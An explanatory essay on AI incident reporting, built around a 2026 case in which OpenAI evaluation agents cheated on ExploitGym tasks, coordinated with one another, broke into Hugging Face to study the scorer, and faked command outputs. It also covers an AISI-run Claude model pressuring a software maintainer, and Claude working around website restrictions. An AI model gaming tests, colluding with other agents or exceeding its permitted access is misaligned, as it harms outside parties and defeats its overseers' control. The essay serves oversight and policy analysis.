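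Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own. OpenAI made the connection after the 19 July alert, when its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because the intruder had taken them. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation.

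### What OpenAI told the public

In a preliminary account published on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) identified the test and GPT-5.6 Sol, and acknowledged that the models had run with reduced safeguards. It left out the warnings in May and June. Its update a week later consisted of seven bullet points. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, contrasted this with the much more detailed report from Hugging Face, the victim.

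Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wanted OpenAI to release the details for others to study and to provide $100 million of computing power for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026). OpenAI described the May activity at a security conference in August and published its full report on 26 August.

The full report disclosed much more than any American law required, including embarrassing facts such as the decision on 27 June. But for five weeks other developers, who might have had the same problem, had to rely on whatever OpenAI was ready to release.

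### What METR could examine

OpenAI also invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. Three researchers spent six days there over three visits. They describe the terms they worked under in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

OpenAI limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July and to seven questions, including what the agents were trying to do, whether they worked together and whether they hid their actions. The researchers agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage, the company's own investigation or its planned fixes. They could therefore explain a good deal about the agents but not why OpenAI kept the test running after the June alert. Aviation investigators would have covered both, as they did when they blamed the FAA for ignoring warnings about helicopters near Washington.

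OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR took no fee, but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. It also acknowledges that it worried a difficult inquiry might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this worry affected some decisions about drafting and redactions, but it stands by its conclusions.

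One reader in the LessWrong discussion *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* objected that no other industry would call such an inquiry independent. Another pointed out that OpenAI had twice let the researchers return for more evidence. That access greatly improved the work. OpenAI had first supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. When METR noted the gaps, OpenAI provided almost 1,200, chosen by a simpler search for any agent that had used the main message board. METR had no right to demand the larger set, and another company could have refused.

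### What the agents were trying to do

The transcripts included each agent's *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

To pass an ExploitGym task, an agent has to retrieve a piece of data called a flag by exploiting one particular flaw in a program. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the programs can't be broken into that way. Agents stuck on impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and within hours they worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task.

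After reading the published paper on the test, they expected an automatic scorer to check how they had got each flag and to fail anyone who had cheated. So they spent days trying to make their cheating look legitimate instead of simply submitting the flags. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The effort was pointless, because OpenAI's version of the test did not check how they had got the flags.

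OpenAI had said in July that the models were after the test's solutions. Locking the solutions away might have been a good remedy if that had been the whole explanation, but the agents already had the flags. The outside inquiry was valuable because it pointed to a different cause, and so to a better remedy, which is to reward an agent for reporting that a task is impossible. OpenAI now does this in some of its training.

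Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined because it might help the others. Some were willing to fail their own task to gather information for the group. A few refused to take part, including one that called the activity "clearly unethical".

### What METR could not settle

METR could not establish how training had produced this behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The agreement excluded those questions. OpenAI had also blocked access to the research model, which accounted for about 95 percent of the agents in the attack, so the researchers could not change its instructions and see whether it behaved differently.

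The amount of evidence was another problem. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. If the average was three million tokens, or about 2.25 million words, someone reading 250 words a minute would need 150 hours to read one transcript and about 100 years of full-time work to read all 1,300.

The researchers therefore gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. One of its summaries obscured that an agent had been malicious and deceptive. METR did not catch the model lying but could not rule that out.

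Some of the evidence was also false, because agents had faked command output in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent. All the fakes METR found were small, obvious tests, and the agents' reasoning suggested that they were trying to deceive the scorer, not people. But subtler tampering would have been harder to find. Aviation investigators do not have to check for tampering by the aircraft itself, though they sometimes have to work with a damaged flight recorder.

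### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI paused some of its training and in late August was still holding back its largest planned run. It tightened its sandboxes and cut off more of its research systems from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also announced compulsory monitoring of the written reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during training and tests that involve tool use.

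OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly, but recognising a known attack is easier than spotting an unfamiliar one. Monitoring is still a sensible remedy because it lets a company test a model's full hacking ability while watching what it does.

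Staff received an alert on 27 June and let the test continue, so an alert alone would not have been enough. OpenAI now expects staff who receive the most serious alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also writing clearer rules on who can stop a test and who can restart it. These changes directly address the mistake in June, but OpenAI is checking them itself, and METR's agreement did not cover them.

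### Failures at a government tester and at Anthropic

A UK AI Security Institute test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 went wrong in July. The institute was running the model with internet access and without the usual safeguards against hacking. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute reported that no harm resulted.

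In October the institute published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which describes an experiment that METR could not do at OpenAI. The institute replayed the situation and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person. This did not reduce the rate of attacks, although the model often said attacking would be harmful when asked separately. So a simple misunderstanding about whether the target was real is unlikely to explain the attacks. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so the improvement may not carry over to ordinary use.

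In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

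One of Anthropic's smaller models sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune reported that the police marked the tip as spam and later criticised the two months it took Anthropic to find and report it. Security staff at Hugging Face noticed an intruder, but a police officer deleting spam would have no reason to suspect an AI company's test. For mistakes like this one, the developer's own records may be the only way to find out what happened.

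### Below California's threshold

California's *SB 53* requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in immediate danger. When he signed the law, the Governor of California (2025) also announced a way for the public to report incidents.

At a hearing on 10 August, a senior official from the office said that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The law covers four kinds of event:

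- someone steals, alters or gains access to model weights, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The attack injured nobody and fell far short of SB 53's definition of a catastrophe. That leaves deception, which the law excludes if it happens during an evaluation designed to bring it out. ExploitGym is designed to bring out hacking, not deception of OpenAI, so a lawyer could argue that this exclusion did not apply. But METR found that the agents were mostly trying to fool an automatic scorer, which makes it harder to argue that the attack counts as deception under the law.

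Under SB 53, a developer can lose control of hundreds of agents while they attack another company and not have to report it until someone is hurt. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the attack. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

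### Reported in Europe

OpenAI did notify the European authorities. Under the AI Act, a serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The developer must report it without undue delay. The Code of Practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days depending on the type of harm, and the types include serious cybersecurity breaches.

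In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, published by the legal site Lawfare, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. The Act's wording allows this in at least two ways. If Hugging Face had blocked the agents at the last moment, there might have been no serious harm to report, even though OpenAI's controls had failed in the same way. The Act's duties apply to models placed on the European market. GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale when it took part in the attack, but a company could argue that a purely internal research model falls outside the Act.

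GovAI adds that even when a developer must report a failure, European law does not require an outside investigation or make the developer routinely share what it learns with other companies. The European Commission could choose to investigate under its own powers, but another developer with the same weakness in its sandbox might never hear about the case.

### Voluntary channels and public databases

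The United States has no general federal duty to report AI incidents. In its 2024 guidance on generative AI, NIST recommended that organisations keep records of incidents and plan how to disclose them. In January 2025, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a playbook for voluntarily sharing information about AI security incidents. The White House task force on AI also has a disclosure process, but no federal statute requires companies to use it.

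Leading developers have also agreed to share information with one another through the Frontier Model Forum. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes the agreement as covering vulnerabilities, threats such as unauthorised access to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The institute found the details of its use unclear. METR noted in August that agents from more than one company had created improvised message boards. Sharing information under the agreement could reveal this sort of pattern, but outsiders can't tell whether anyone shared it in time to help.

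The AI Incident Database and similar public collections rely mainly on news stories and other published reports (CSET, 2025). They are useful for harms that many people can see, such as a chatbot giving dangerous advice, but their contributors have almost no way to learn about a failure inside a developer's test environment. A volunteer could have added the break-in to a database after Hugging Face's announcement, but nobody outside OpenAI could have reported the June alert, which would have been more useful because there was still time to act on it.

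### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The closest American precedent for an AI investigator was the Cyber Safety Review Board, which brought together government officials and security experts from private companies. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021, with the NTSB as a model. Like the NTSB, it could only recommend changes, but it lacked the NTSB's power to compel anyone to hand over evidence.

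Its best-known inquiry concerned a 2023 breach in which hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key, a kind of digital master key, to read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The State Department discovered the intrusion, partly thanks to detailed activity logs it had paid extra for, and told Microsoft.

In April 2024 the board concluded that the attack was preventable and that "Microsoft's security culture was inadequate". The board's repeated questions had already led Microsoft to add a correction, in March 2024, to a post that gave a likely explanation of how the hackers got the key. Microsoft had left the post uncorrected for months after realising that it had no evidence for part of the explanation.

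Microsoft then tied part of its senior executives' pay to security goals, and by September 2024 it had the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers working on security. The board's report was not the only cause, because Microsoft had started a new security programme in November 2023 and had large government contracts to protect. But Microsoft's president accepted the board's criticisms before Congress, and the company expanded the programme soon after the report. A body without legal powers can evidently influence even a very large company that cooperates and has customers to lose.

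In January 2025, while the board was investigating how Chinese hackers had entered American phone networks, the new administration dismissed its members and those of other Homeland Security advisory committees. The inquiry ended without a report. The administration could do this without asking Congress because an executive order had created the board. A similar AI board would have the same weakness unless Congress created it by law.

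### Designs for an AI failure-learning body

The least demanding proposal, from the Washington policy group the Federation of American Scientists, is a hub where companies could report AI failures voluntarily and in confidence. It would be fairly cheap, and companies afraid to report failures might use it more readily than a regulator's website. But AI developers, unlike the pilots who report to NASA, have no licence to protect, so most of the hub's reports would probably come from careful companies.

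CSET favours a mix of compulsory and voluntary reporting, with a channel for the public, journalists and watchdog groups, and an independent agency to investigate. A victim like Hugging Face could then report an attack before the responsible developer had recognised its own part, and the agency would be responsible for comparing reports from both sides.

GovAI's seven recommendations respond more directly to the events of 2026. They would extend compulsory reporting to near misses and to failures during training, testing and internal use. They would also require independent investigations of serious cases and make developers preserve specified data for them. GovAI also wants more reliable ways to tell whose agent did what. Hugging Face waited four days after its announcement for OpenAI to identify the intruder, and a less cooperative developer, or one with worse records, might never have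 come forward.

GovAI proposes testing limited legal protection for developers to encourage them to report failures early and candidly. Developers would then have to plan repairs, and someone would check that the repairs were made and share the lessons with the rest of the industry. INPO performs that last step for nuclear plants, but METR's inquiry at OpenAI had no equivalent.

Some proposals would not have covered the July break-in, which was driven by a model that was still an internal prototype. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025), for example, argues for treating frontier AI as "security-critical", like nuclear power and aviation, and for compulsory reporting, but only of failures after deployment.

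Representative Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act covers near misses, so it might have led OpenAI to report the warning signs. If the Act had been law and had applied to OpenAI's research model, and if its seven-day deadline had started with the alert on 27 June, the report would have been due on 4 July, a week before the agents got into Hugging Face. But the on-call staff would have had to recognise the event as reportable, and they did not think it serious enough to stop the test. The bill also bars the government from using reports to regulate, so even if officials had known about the danger, they would have had no power under it to stop the test.

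Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced a broader House bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, with four cosponsors from both parties. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post, describes it as the core of their earlier Great American AI Act, combining oversight of frontier developers, independent evaluation and reporting.

The bills and proposals also need a shared definition of what to report. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine reporting systems in other safety-critical industries, found no consensus on what counts as an AI incident. Too high a threshold excludes cases like the Hugging Face break-in, while developers could use one that is too low to bury serious cases under thousands of reports about agents that tried a forbidden website and gave up. One workable compromise would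 be for developers to report immediately when an agent gets past a security boundary and to send regular totals of failed attempts.

### Can anyone learn from AI failures in time?

The main objection to relying on this kind of learning is that AI failures may be too novel to anticipate, too well hidden to find or too large to survive. Aviation investigators have studied crashes for decades, and the laws of aerodynamics have stayed the same, whereas AI developers replace their models every few months. A lesson about how one model escapes may not apply to its successor, which may also be better at hiding.

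The Hugging Face case suggests that earlier failures can warn developers about new kinds of attack. OpenAI called it the first known attack by a group of automated agents acting without authorisation, but its main elements were familiar. Researchers have known for about a decade that AI systems find unintended ways to score well on tests. Agents had been leaving one another notes since May. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks on ExploitGym, and those made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI could have learned about the danger of unsolvable tasks before the attack, without predicting the exact route its agents would take.

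Failures that a model hides are harder to investigate. METR could reconstruct the agents' aims because the agents wrote them down in fairly readable English and made little effort to conceal them from people. A future model might reason less openly or edit its records more skilfully. Investigators could store logs out of agents' reach, use another company's model to read them, and place false targets in a test to see what an agent does. These measures would help, but none can guarantee that a capable model has left an honest record.

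Learning from failures cannot protect against a failure too large to survive. Disasters often follow smaller failures, so supporters can argue for collecting near misses, but this helps only if someone acts on them. The study of airlines by Madsen and colleagues found that companies learned from near misses only when the danger had been obvious, and it was not obvious to OpenAI's staff on 27 June. The agents got into Hugging Face 14 days later. An outside body could have used that time only if it had heard about the alert, understood it, and either persuaded OpenAI to stop the test or had the power to order it to.
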